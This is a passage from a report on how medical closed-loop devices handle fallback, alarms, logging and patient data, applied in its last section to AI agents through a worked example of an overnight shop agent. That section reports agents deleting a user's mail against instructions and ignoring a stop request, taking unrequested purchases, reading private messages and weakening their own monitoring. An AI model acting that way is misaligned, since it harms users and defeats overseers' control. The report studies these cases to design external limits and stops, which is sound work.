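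Of the 26 people in the Stanford group who had stopped by the end of the year, 16 blamed problems with the sensor. Others had trouble getting supplies or were afraid of low blood sugar. The young people who gave up said the system's worst features were calibration, the number of alarms and the time needed to make it work. In Boston, the main complaints were calibrations and forced exits from closed-loop mode.

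The people who stopped using the system were often those with the most to gain from it. *Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* found that the odds of stopping were 2.7 times higher for each additional percentage point of HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months. On a pump that switched out of automated mode when glucose was high, people with frequent high glucose would have triggered more exits, but the study does not establish that this is why they stopped.

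The 670G still helped many of its users. Among the 92 young people, time in the healthy glucose range rose from 50.7% to 56.9% in six months, even though Auto Mode was running only about half the time by then. Good preparation may help people stay in Auto Mode. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, participants began with structured training and wore only the sensor for the first week. Nobody dropped out, and at one year they were in Auto Mode 85.6% of the time. The study had also selected its participants, so these results can't be attributed to the training alone.

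### What its successor changed

Medtronic redesigned the algorithm for the MiniMed 780G so that it leaves automation less often. It no longer exits because of high glucose, even above 300 mg/dL. Timothy Bailey, a diabetes specialist quoted in a 2020 conference report in The Hospitalist, said regulators first saw exits as a safety feature "because they perceived the standard of care as safe". They later accepted that automated systems were generally safer than managing diabetes without them, and allowed the new system to have fewer rules.

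Bailey's point applies to any fallback. Leaving automation makes a person safer only if the fallback state is safer, and for a sleeping teenager with a glucose of 320 mg/dL it usually isn't. Exiting at that point stops the controller's extra insulin and relies on someone who may not wake up.

*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the new algorithm in 157 adolescents and adults over about three months. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in automation, leaving about eight and a half hours a week outside it, and automation stopped an average of 1.2 times a week. The most common causes were the user switching it off (0.3 a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2). In the trials that supported the 670G's approval, median time in automation had been 75.8% for adolescents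 and 88.0% for adults.

Those trials are a fairer comparison than the clinic studies, because people in trials tend to be more motivated. Carlson and colleagues enrolled only people with at least six months' pump experience who were willing to calibrate the sensor. The trial had no control group, and several of its authors worked for Medtronic. In ordinary use, exits from automation are about as frequent, and time in automation is slightly lower. *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* reports about one exit a week, roughly half of them chosen by the user, and 85% of the time in automation.

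The FLAIR trial compared the two algorithms directly in 113 people aged 14 to 29, who used each for three months in random order. Time in range was 57% at the start, 63% with the 670G and 67% with the new algorithm. The four-point difference is about an hour a day. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the new algorithm also produced fewer alerts. Fewer exits probably account for part of the extra time in range, but the new algorithm also gave automatic correction boluses and could aim for a lower target, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

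### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many alarms, especially ones that turn out not to matter, respond more slowly or stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue. Even when each alarm is reasonable by itself, the total can be more than a person will put up with for years.

In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, 25 of 75 children stopped using their glucose sensors over two years. Seven of the 25 stopped mostly because of too many alarms, which was the most common specific reason. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, describes alarms that disturbed sleep and social life, some of them set off by an inaccurate sensor. A false alarm at night wakes the user unnecessarily and gives them a reason to doubt the next alarm.

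Counting only the people who quit leaves out a group at greater risk, those who keep the device but ignore its alarms. Someone who silences alarms half asleep may believe they are still protected, while a person who has thrown away the sensor knows their glucose is unmonitored.

Better sensors and fewer forced exits reduce alarms but don't eliminate them. About a quarter of the exits from automation in Carlson and colleagues' trial happened between midnight and six in the morning, so exits were no less likely at night than during the day. At 1.2 exits a week, that is about one night-time exit every three weeks. Connection problems also persist in other systems, and made up 27% of the problems reported in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, which followed users of an open-source insulin system.

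The five American systems suggest a way to decide which faults should wake someone. A silent notice would often be enough until morning if the fallback is reasonably safe for several hours and automation will resume by itself, as when Omnipod 5 loses its signal. Blocked tubing justifies a loud alarm because the user has to replace the infusion set, and so does glucose that was low or falling when the signal was lost.

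### When a defibrillator's lead fails

Defibrillator patients have the opposite problem, since they may hear an alarm once in ten years and not recognise it. The most serious faults involve the lead, the insulated wire between the implant and the heart. A damaged lead can produce electrical noise that the device misclassifies as fibrillation, and the patient may get repeated shocks while awake. The damaged lead can also fail to carry a shock that the patient needs.

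Modern ICDs regularly measure the lead's electrical resistance, and an abnormal value can reveal damage before it causes harm. Depending on the model and its settings, the device alerts the patient with a tone or a vibration, or sends a message to the clinic through a transmitter in the patient's home. The patient has to call the clinic, which can check the lead and reprogram the device or arrange a replacement.

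No fallback here is as harmless as a fixed basal rate. Turning the shocks off would leave the patient unprotected, while leaving them on risks unnecessary shocks triggered by noise. A clinician has to weigh these risks, so the alert needs to reach one quickly. A tone works poorly if the patient is hard of hearing or mistakes it for a phone. Patients should hear the tone at the clinic, have a number to call, and know whether the clinic receives alerts directly.

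### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

A fallback mode often depends on a person who has had little to do for months. The FDA's guidance identifies the risks of this passive role as automation bias (trusting the device's output without checking it), complacency (watching the device less closely) and skill degradation (losing the ability to take over).

Automation bias and complacency can both affect people who rely on an insulin pump. The 780G fills in the sensor's reading automatically when the user opens the bolus menu. If the sensor reads 180 mg/dL and the true value is 120, a correction to 110 at 50 mg/dL per unit comes to 1.4 units, enough to lower the true value to 50. A user who felt well and checked with a fingerstick would catch the mistake, but one with automation bias would accept the dose. A complacent parent might stop looking at the pump and miss that it has been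 in a fallback mode since lunch.

Habits learned under automation can also be wrong in a fallback mode. ADCES advises users of all five systems to treat a mild low with 5 to 10 g of carbohydrate instead of the traditional 15 g, because the controller will already have reduced or suspended insulin. A fallback mode with a fixed rate makes no such reduction, so a person who eats their usual 5 g may stay low. They are unlikely to think of the 15 g rule unless someone has taught them when it applies.

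Good glucose results do not show whether long-term users can still manage by hand, because the controller was doing much of the dosing when researchers took the measurements. People who abandoned the 670G went back to ordinary pumps or injections after months of automation, which is some indirect evidence that a short period on an automated system does not make manual treatment impossible. But Lal and colleagues found that people who used Auto Mode more had lower HbA1c, and nearly all of these early users had learned to dose by hand first. A child who starts on an automated pump soon after diagnosis may develop few manual skills.

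The FDA recommends that manufacturers record how users in clinical studies respond when faults occur and fallback modes begin. Comparing the responses of people in their first year of automation with those of people in their fifth would directly test for skill loss. Clinics could run a simpler test at the annual review by asking users to calculate a meal dose on paper and explain what they would do if the pump stopped at night. They could also update the programmed basal rates at that visit.

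## Recording what the device did and who may see it

An insulin pump user whose blood sugar drops overnight may remember only an alarm and a low reading. To explain the drop, an investigator has to know what the sensor reported, what the controller ordered, what the pump delivered and what the user did, and in what order. The order can be hard to establish because the sensor, controller and pump may come from three manufacturers and keep time by separate clocks. If the pump's clock runs four minutes slow, a bolus can appear to come before the reading that prompted it.

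### What American rules require

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets a legal minimum for insulin controllers designed to work with separately authorised sensors and pumps. It grew out of the agency's 2019 decision on Tandem's Control-IQ. The rule treats failure to find the root cause of a malfunction as a health risk in itself, and manufacturers must test the device's logging to reduce that risk. The logging paragraph, 21 CFR 862.1356(b)(4), lists four kinds of critical event.

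| Required entry | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the controller, and confirmations from connected devices | An order to stop insulin, and the pump's reply | Did the pump receive the order? |
| Malfunctions of the controller, and those that other devices report to it | A blocked pump or a sensor that shuts down | Was a part already failing? |
| Alarms and alerts, and their acknowledgements | A low-glucose alarm that somebody silences | Did the system warn anyone, and did anyone respond? |
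| Connectivity events | The controller loses the pump and finds it again | Could the devices communicate at the time? |

A confirmation shows only that the pump accepted an order; the insulin may still have leaked out at the infusion site.

Manufacturers must also show that the system handles and logs critical events properly during and after a lost connection. In practice the pump needs its own memory, because the controller can't record the pump's events while the two are disconnected.

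The FDA requires the device to keep the record for "an adequate period" but doesn't specify a number of days. The period must be long enough for someone to audit the communications between devices and share relevant information with the companies responsible for the devices. Records overwritten after a week would be of little use to a patient who first mentions a severe low at a clinic visit a month after it happened.

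The four categories do not include glucose readings, meal entries, doses the user gives directly on the pump, or changes of settings. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers most of this gap by recommending a log of system variables and parameters, every mode switch (including entry into a fallback mode), all inputs to the user interface, and anything else essential for finding the cause of a failure or injury. It also suggests recording the number of automatic adjustments and of clinician interventions. A count is much less useful than a list with times, since 40 adjustments over a night mean something different from 40 in an hour. The guidance is not binding, so a controller can meet the American rule with a log that leaves out the readings it acted on.

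### Reconstructing a low at three in the morning

Suppose a woman uses a controller on her phone with a separate sensor and pump. She needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. If the pump loses contact with the controller, it returns to a programmed basal rate of 0.8 units an hour. An alarm wakes her at 03:05. The combined log is below, with the clocks already matched.

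| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 23:45 | User enters 30 g of carbohydrate; controller orders 3 units; pump confirms and reports delivery |
| 01:30 | Sensor reads 105 mg/dL and falling; controller orders the pump to stop insulin; no confirmation |
| 01:31 | Controller loses the pump; alarm sounds |
| 01:33 | Somebody acknowledges the alarm on the phone |
| 03:00 | Connection returns; pump reports 1.2 units of basal insulin delivered since 01:30 |
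| 03:05 | Sensor reads 58 mg/dL; alarm sounds; controller orders a stop; pump confirms |
| 03:10 | User enters a fingerstick reading of 56 mg/dL |

The lost connection is the obvious suspect. The controller tried to stop the insulin, the order never arrived, and the pump kept going for an hour and a half:

0.8 units an hour × 1.5 hours = 1.2 units

1.2 units × 50 mg/dL per unit = 60 mg/dL

But insulin works slowly, so only a small part of those 1.2 units could have acted by 03:05. Most of the fall from 105 to 58 must have come from earlier insulin, probably the 3 units at 23:45. The outage matters more for what happens next, because most of the 1.2 units have yet to act and the woman may need more carbohydrate than she usually takes for a mild low.

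The log doesn't show why the 3 units were too much. She may have eaten less than 30 g, or her meal setting may be too strong. The log also doesn't show who silenced the alarm at 01:33 or whether that person was awake enough to read it, so an investigator has to ask her.

With other entries, the same low would have a different explanation.

| Cause | Entries that would point to it | What a missing entry would leave unknown |
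|---|---|---|
| Controller error | Accurate readings are low and falling, but the controller orders more insulin and the pump confirms | Without the readings, whether the order was reasonable |
| Pump fault | The pump confirms an order to stop, but its own delivery record shows insulin still flowing | Without the delivery record, whether the pump obeyed |
| Sensor fault | The sensor reads 160 while a fingerstick reads 80, and the controller doses correctly for 160 | Without an independent reading, whether the sensor was wrong |
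| User's action | A manual bolus, a false meal entry or a changed setting comes before the fall | Without user inputs, who decided on the extra insulin |
| Lost connection | An order gets no confirmation, and a disconnection follows | Without connectivity events, whether the pump ignored the order or never received it |

If the controller had stored only the four kinds of event in the American rule, the investigator would see an order for 3 units at 23:45 but not the meal entry that prompted it. The readings of 105 and 58 might be missing too, along with the fingerstick that makes a sensor fault at 03:10 unlikely. The investigator could tell that the connection failed, and might well blame that failure for the whole low.

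### What a defibrillator stores and sends

An ICD can't keep every heartbeat for years, so it saves recordings of the episodes it detects. Each recording includes an electrogram, which is the electrical signal the device picked up from the heart before and during treatment, along with the time between beats, how the device classified each beat, and what therapy it delivered. A cardiologist can use these to work out whether a shock followed a real ventricular tachycardia, a harmless fast rhythm, or noise from a broken lead. Noise often produces intervals too short to separate real heartbeats.

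A rhythm slower than the lowest programmed zone may leave no recording. A patient could faint from a tachycardia of 160 beats a minute, and the device's history could show no arrhythmia because its lowest zone started above that rate. One advantage of a record-only zone is that it can capture these slower rhythms without adding shocks.

A bedside transmitter or phone app sends an ICD's data from the patient's home to the manufacturer's server, where clinic staff can view scheduled reports and alerts. The CONNECT trial (Crossley et al., 2011) randomly assigned 1,997 patients to remote monitoring with automatic alerts or to ordinary clinic visits. The median time from an event to a clinician's decision about it was 4.6 days with remote monitoring and 22 days without.

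It is less clear whether faster review helps patients live longer. In the IN-TIME trial of 664 people with heart failure, published in 2014, 10 patients died within a year with remote monitoring and 27 without it. REM-HF, a British trial of 1,650 patients published in 2017, found no benefit. In the monitored group, 42.4% died or went into hospital for a cardiovascular problem, compared with 40.8% of the others. Devices in IN-TIME transmitted every day and a central team backed up the clinics, while staff in REM-HF reviewed data weekly. That may explain the different results, but the trials also used different devices, and IN-TIME had few deaths. Sending data probably does little good unless somebody reviews it promptly and knows how to respond.

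Even 4.6 days is a long time after a serious event. An alert can reach the server within minutes on a Friday night and go unread until Monday, because many clinics check only in working hours. Patients need to know this when they agree to monitoring, because someone who believes a nurse is watching may not call an ambulance after several shocks.

### What a brain stimulator records

Medtronic's Percept stimulators can record the brain signal at home as well as respond to it. The device stores ten-minute averages of the chosen rhythm's strength, and the stimulation current, for up to about 60 days. The clinician downloads these data at a visit and can see, for example, whether the signal rises each morning before the first dose of medicine.

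Ten-minute averages are too coarse to show fast changes. In single-threshold mode, the current can move between its limits in a quarter of a second. An average of 2.5 milliamps could mean that the current stayed at 2.5 throughout or switched between 2.0 and 3.0 dozens of times. A patient who felt a jolt at 10:14 would probably find nothing in the stored averages to explain it.

Patients can log events and symptoms that the device cannot measure. The clinician sets up labels such as "took medication" or "dyskinesia", and the patient selects one on the handset when it applies. The stimulator can then record the brain's rhythms for about half a minute. This recording begins after the patient marks the event, so it may miss the onset of a brief symptom. NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator handles this better. When the patient or a relative swipes a magnet over the implant, the device saves a recording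 that includes the time before the swipe.

Both methods depend on somebody noticing, so a caregiver's diary can usefully add the changes of mood that a patient may miss.

### The dispute over patients' access

Hugo Campos, an American with an ICD, became the best-known campaigner for patients' access to their own device data. His implant sent information to its manufacturer and his clinic, but he could not read it himself. He wanted to compare his heart rhythms with his daily habits, and argued that data from his own body should be available to him first. He even took a course in programming cardiac devices and bought a used device programmer.

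Manufacturers and some doctors have objected that raw heart signals are easy to misread, that worried patients could overwhelm clinics with questions, and that a new route for data out of an implant might give an attacker a way in. The security objection is a good reason to make access read-only. The risk of misreading is a weaker reason to refuse access, since a clinic can supply an explanation with the data. People with insulin pumps already see nearly everything their controllers do, but they need that information to treat themselves, while ICD patients can seldom act on an episode without help. The strongest argument for giving patients access to ICD data is that they could check whether the device is working as they were told it would, and could take the record to another doctor.

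American patients have a legal right to much of this data, but not all of it. Under the privacy law HIPAA, a clinic must give patients who ask a copy of the records it uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days. Those records include any device report in the patient's file, but may not include detailed data that only the manufacturer holds, because HIPAA does not usually bind device makers directly. In 2017 guidance, the FDA told manufacturers that they may share patient-specific data on request without the agency's prior approval, but it did not require them to.

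Campos and other patients and researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for permission to get around the digital locks on device data. The Library of Congress granted an exemption in 2015 and has renewed it every three years since. Patients can therefore break the encryption on data from their own devices without violating copyright law's ban on bypassing such locks, but manufacturers don't have to help them.

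European patients have stronger rights on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, from whichever organisation controls it, which can be the manufacturer. Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has also given users of connected products, including medical devices, a right to the data those products generate. Products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must give users direct access to this data where relevant and technically feasible. The Act covers raw and lightly processed data but not the conclusions a company draws from it, so a patient might get their heart signals without the manufacturer's analysis.

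The FDA's rule for insulin controllers requires the device's record to be available for sharing with the makers of connected devices. The rule's paragraph on logging does not mention the user.

### Privacy and a police investigation

A log detailed enough to explain a patient's low blood sugar at night also shows when the patient sleeps, eats and exercises. Other people may want that information for purposes the patient never considered.

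In 2016 a fire damaged Ross Compton's house in Middletown, Ohio. He told police that he had packed some belongings, broken a window with his cane and carried the bags to his car. Police obtained a warrant for the data in his pacemaker. A cardiologist who reviewed his heart rate, pacing and rhythms around the time of the fire thought it highly improbable that a man in his condition had done all this. Prosecutors charged Compton with arson and insurance fraud, and in 2017 a judge refused to exclude the data.

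Compton could not have switched off the recording, and he had accepted the pacemaker because he needed treatment. The data were also weak evidence of what he did, because fear or illness can raise a heart rate as well as carrying bags can. A shorter retention period would protect patients from this kind of use but would also destroy evidence that might help them after an injury. One compromise is to delete detailed data on a schedule and let patients keep the data from around an event. An investigator could still ask a court for whatever remains, so patients should know before implantation that people other than their clinician may read it.

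### Logs in liability cases

When an injured patient sues, the log can settle which company's device failed. The manufacturers of a closed system usually agree in advance who will pay. But Novacheck, Burnett and Brinson (2019) explain in *Interoperability in Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* that an open system may combine devices from companies with no contract between them. They are lawyers who advise manufacturers, and they want devices to keep comprehensive logs of communications, user inputs, conditions, operations and device states, which is considerably more than the FDA went on to require. In an accident involving several devices, such a "black box" log may be the only objective evidence.

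Novacheck and colleagues write that the black box can prove the patient's case if a device malfunctioned, but they expect it to help the manufacturer more often, by contradicting what an injured and sympathetic patient remembers. They add that if a patient claims the warnings were confusing, years of data showing that the patient followed them correctly can support the company's defence. These predictions are based on experience in other product cases, and the paper gives no figures on outcomes in insulin cases.

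Under American court rules, anyone with possession, custody or control of relevant data must preserve it once a lawsuit is likely. Data from an insulin system may be on the patient's phone, in the pump and on several companies' servers, any of which may be deleting it automatically. Courts can punish the loss of evidence severely. Novacheck and colleagues cite a 2014 drug case in which the judge told jurors that they could draw negative conclusions from missing evidence. The jury awarded $6 billion in punitive damages, which the court later cut to $36.8 million.

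Patients, like manufacturers, have a duty to preserve device data. If the data is on the patient's phone, the paper advises the manufacturer to write promptly to the patient's lawyer about preserving it. It notes that a manufacturer that doesn't may lose the chance to have claims struck out if the data disappears. A patient who wipes or trades in their phone after severe low blood sugar could therefore damage their own case, so they should export the history first and keep the pump and sensor.

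A log that only the manufacturer can decode gives the manufacturer an advantage in a dispute, because the patient's expert may have to rely on the company's software to learn what the device did. A documented export format would help, as would a way to detect altered entries. Novacheck and colleagues recommend a secure audit trail, though mainly to stop one manufacturer from paying for another's fault.

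### When the EU AI Act's duties begin

The EU's AI Act contains logging and oversight duties that would go further than the American rule, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this includes most medical devices that use AI. The original date was a year earlier. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The deadline for high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, such as those used in hiring, is 2 December 2027.

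Three articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

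The six-month minimum is more specific than the FDA's "adequate period", but Article 12 is vaguer about what the log must contain. For a medical device, it does not list entries such as commands and confirmations.

Some closed-loop devices will fall outside these articles. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An insulin controller with a neural network would almost certainly count. A brain stimulator that compares one signal with two thresholds might not, even though it acts on the patient just as directly. A manufacturer could therefore have stricter logging duties for one controller than for another that does the same job.

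The duties could also change before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, so devices remain fully covered. However, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the amended Act lets the Commission limit requirements where device law already contains similar ones. MedTech Europe, an industry body, objects to parallel duties under two laws and wants to reopen the question in a separate revision of the device rules, according to its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*.

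Manufacturers designing a device now also lack most of the technical standards they would use to show compliance. The European Parliament briefing reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

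## Applying these designs to AI agents

Someone who hands work to an AI agent, like the designer of an insulin pump, has to make the important decisions in advance. Papers on AI agents seldom compare them to medical devices. The closest example, *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026), calls for informed consent and human override for AI systems that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa without a clinician's review, but those systems do not deliver treatment. The parallels below with pumps, defibrillators and brain stimulators are therefore inferences, though agent developers have reached some of the same designs independently.

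### An agent that works overnight

Suppose the owner of a small print shop lets an agent answer her email and pay her suppliers from 23:00 to 07:00, while she sleeps. Her suppliers load their vans at 06:00 and ship only paid orders, so some payments can't wait until she wakes. She sets these permissions beforehand.

| | What the agent may do alone | What waits for morning |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Pay up to $200 at a time and $500 a night, to five suppliers at bank accounts she has listed | Larger payments, new recipients, changed bank details, refunds |
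| Email | Send up to 20 replies a night to existing customers about orders and delivery dates | First messages to anyone new, complaints, anything that commits her to a contract |
| Deletion | Archive messages | Permanent deletion |

The permissions lapse after 30 days unless she renews them. At $500 a night, the agent could still spend $15,000 in that time, so she also sets a monthly limit of $3,000.

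*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and 58.9% said they would never give one access to email or other personal information.

### What happens when people approve every action

The shop owner could instead stay up and approve each action. Salerno and colleagues studied how well people do this. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures are probably worse.

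Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

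The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click. But the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses alone to explain.

Claude Code users look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but the figures suggest that the shop owner would do better to spend two minutes at 23:00 reviewing the agent's plan for the night than to approve forty actions one by one.

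An approval prompt can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. It gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the person can't know without reading it.

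In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that oversight also wears down the person doing it. They draw on earlier research and report no new experiment. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plans, tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Over months, they argue, the user also loses attention and skill, a risk that the FDA warns of with closed-loop devices and that Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. Much of the evidence they cite comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation, so nobody yet knows how quickly people who supervise agents lose the ability to do it.

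### Choosing the points at which a person decides

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that people cannot approve every step of a long task. Their *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents recommends that people decide at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers can relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

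Singapore's own framework for agents, which the companion report cites, names four triggers for human approval. The shop owner could apply them as follows:

- **High stakes:** a payment of $900.
- **An irreversible action:** permanently deleting a customer's messages.
- **Unusual behaviour:** 15 replies in ten minutes from an agent that normally sends five in a night.
- **A boundary the user has set:** any message from her lawyer.

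Reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. Salerno and colleagues point out that deleting a file matters little if a backup exists, and suggest that permission requests show whether and how the user can undo the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact, then applies prohibitions first, automatic permissions second, and refers any remaining actions to a person. In the shop owner's case, those remaining actions go on a list for the morning.

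The Singapore report mainly records what developers, regulators and researchers recommend or already do. Their agreement is a reason to take checkpoints seriously, but it does not show how much harm checkpoints prevent.

### Limits outside the model

An insulin pump's maximum rate applies no matter what the controller calculates. The equivalent for the overnight agent is a gate, a separate program between the agent and the shop's bank and mailbox. Only the gate has the passwords, so the agent must send it each request, and the gate passes the request on only if it is within the owner's limits.

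Telling the agent to stay under $500 is different, because the agent may not obey. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

As with insulin, the gate has to limit the total as well as each payment. Suppose the agent has paid $180 and $150 and now asks to pay $190.

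$180 + $150 + $190 = $520

The third payment is under $200 but would take the night's total over $500, so the gate holds it. The gate counts a payment as soon as it sends the order, even if the bank has not settled it, just as a pump should count insulin that has not yet acted. It also treats the night as a single period, because if the total reset at midnight, the agent could spend $500 at 23:50 and another $500 at 00:10.

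Permitted actions can add up to something the owner has forbidden. An agent could pay a $380 invoice as two payments of $190, each within the limits, even though the owner wanted to see anything above $200. So the gate has to link payments to invoices. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applies a similar idea to the reviewer's screen, grouping the evidence around the cumulative consequences of an agent's actions instead of listing events by time.

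A simple program can easily check amounts and account numbers. Judging whether an email commits the shop to a contract requires interpreting the email, so the gate would need a second AI model, and such models make mistakes. Yan built a program that uses one to sort an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, and then simulated a rule that blocked one category. The program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. A second model is worth having, but the limits on money and recipients should not depend on it. GlucOS is arranged the same way, with a simple controller that bounds the neural network.

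Users can also remove a limit without realising it. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing a programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. The shop owner avoids this mistake by naming the bank account in her rule. If she let the agent pay any invoice from a known sender, anyone who broke into that sender's mailbox could send an invoice that the agent would pay.

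Strict isolation takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which confine an agent's tools to a closed environment, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A gate with five suppliers is manageable, but one for a company with 5,000 would need someone to maintain it.

### Standing consent with a scope and an end date

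Yan's experiment is the closest available test of standing consent for agents, and the results are discouraging. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants had to decide whether to allow each action. Others decided only on actions that an AI model had not already allowed. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

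| | Approve every action | Review by an AI model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had personally approved 133. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no useful ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

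Approving every action worked best, though it still let through about two in five unrequested actions. The setting favoured it, because sessions lasted about 11 minutes and had 18 prompts, which left little time for fatigue. The participants also had no real money at stake, and the four broad categories gave them few ways to write a precise rule. Yan assigned some of the standing-rules group later and not at random. The difference between approving every action and review by an AI model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

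The experiment shows that a rule has to settle something, not that standing consent can't work. The overnight agent has an advantage here because nobody is awake to say yes, so if it asks, the action stays blocked until morning.

Narrower rules should help too. Yan suggests basing them on the recipient or the amount, so that repeated approvals for one person could become a rule for that person alone, once the user confirms it. Conleash, a system described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and the details of the request. Under such a rule, the shop owner's consent to pay her paper supplier $180 might cover later payments of up to $200 to the same account, but not payments to a different account in the supplier's name.

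An end date on consent makes the user review the arrangement before it becomes a habit. She should also have to renew consent when the agent gets a new tool or its developer replaces the underlying model, as a patient should when an update gives an implant new functions. She could grant permissions in stages, as in AndroidAPS. For example, the agent might only draft replies in the first week, send them in the second, and make payments from the third.

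Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a general rule for such steps. An agent's scope should grow only where evidence supports bounded authority, detection of failures, safe recovery and workable human control, among other things. They offer this as a heuristic, not a tested standard. A run of approvals should not count as evidence, because Salerno and colleagues warn that people may click "allow" repeatedly out of fatigue or because a deadline is close. The gate should therefore not widen its own limits because a user has approved its requests on thirty mornings.

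### Adjusting, pausing and stopping

The medical devices offer several kinds of override, and each has a counterpart for the shop.

| Override on a device | Counterpart for the overnight agent |
|---|---|
| A temporary target, or Boost, which ends by itself | A higher payment limit for a busy weekend, which reverts on Monday |
| Pausing adaptive brain stimulation | The agent drafts replies but sends nothing and pays nothing |
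| A magnet over a defibrillator | Her business partner can suspend payments by phone but can't raise any limit |
| Deactivation by a clinician | She withdraws the agent's access to the bank and the mailbox |

Bengio and colleagues likewise want graduated interventions, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it or shutting it down. They also want the controls to work outside the agent's reasoning, where it can't tamper with them. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, recommends that kill switches work this way too, and a Chinese safety framework calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. Since some agents have weakened their own monitoring, the shop's stop command should go to the gate, which can refuse every request whether or not the agent cooperates.

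Microsoft is also trying to influence how the model itself responds. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models, a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company is asking for feedback on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Its main provisions are that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing the job (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

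A model trained this way would be easier for the gate to control, since it would not look for gaps in the limits. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a code only describes the behavior a developer wants from a model. If training fails to produce that behavior, a switch outside the model still works.

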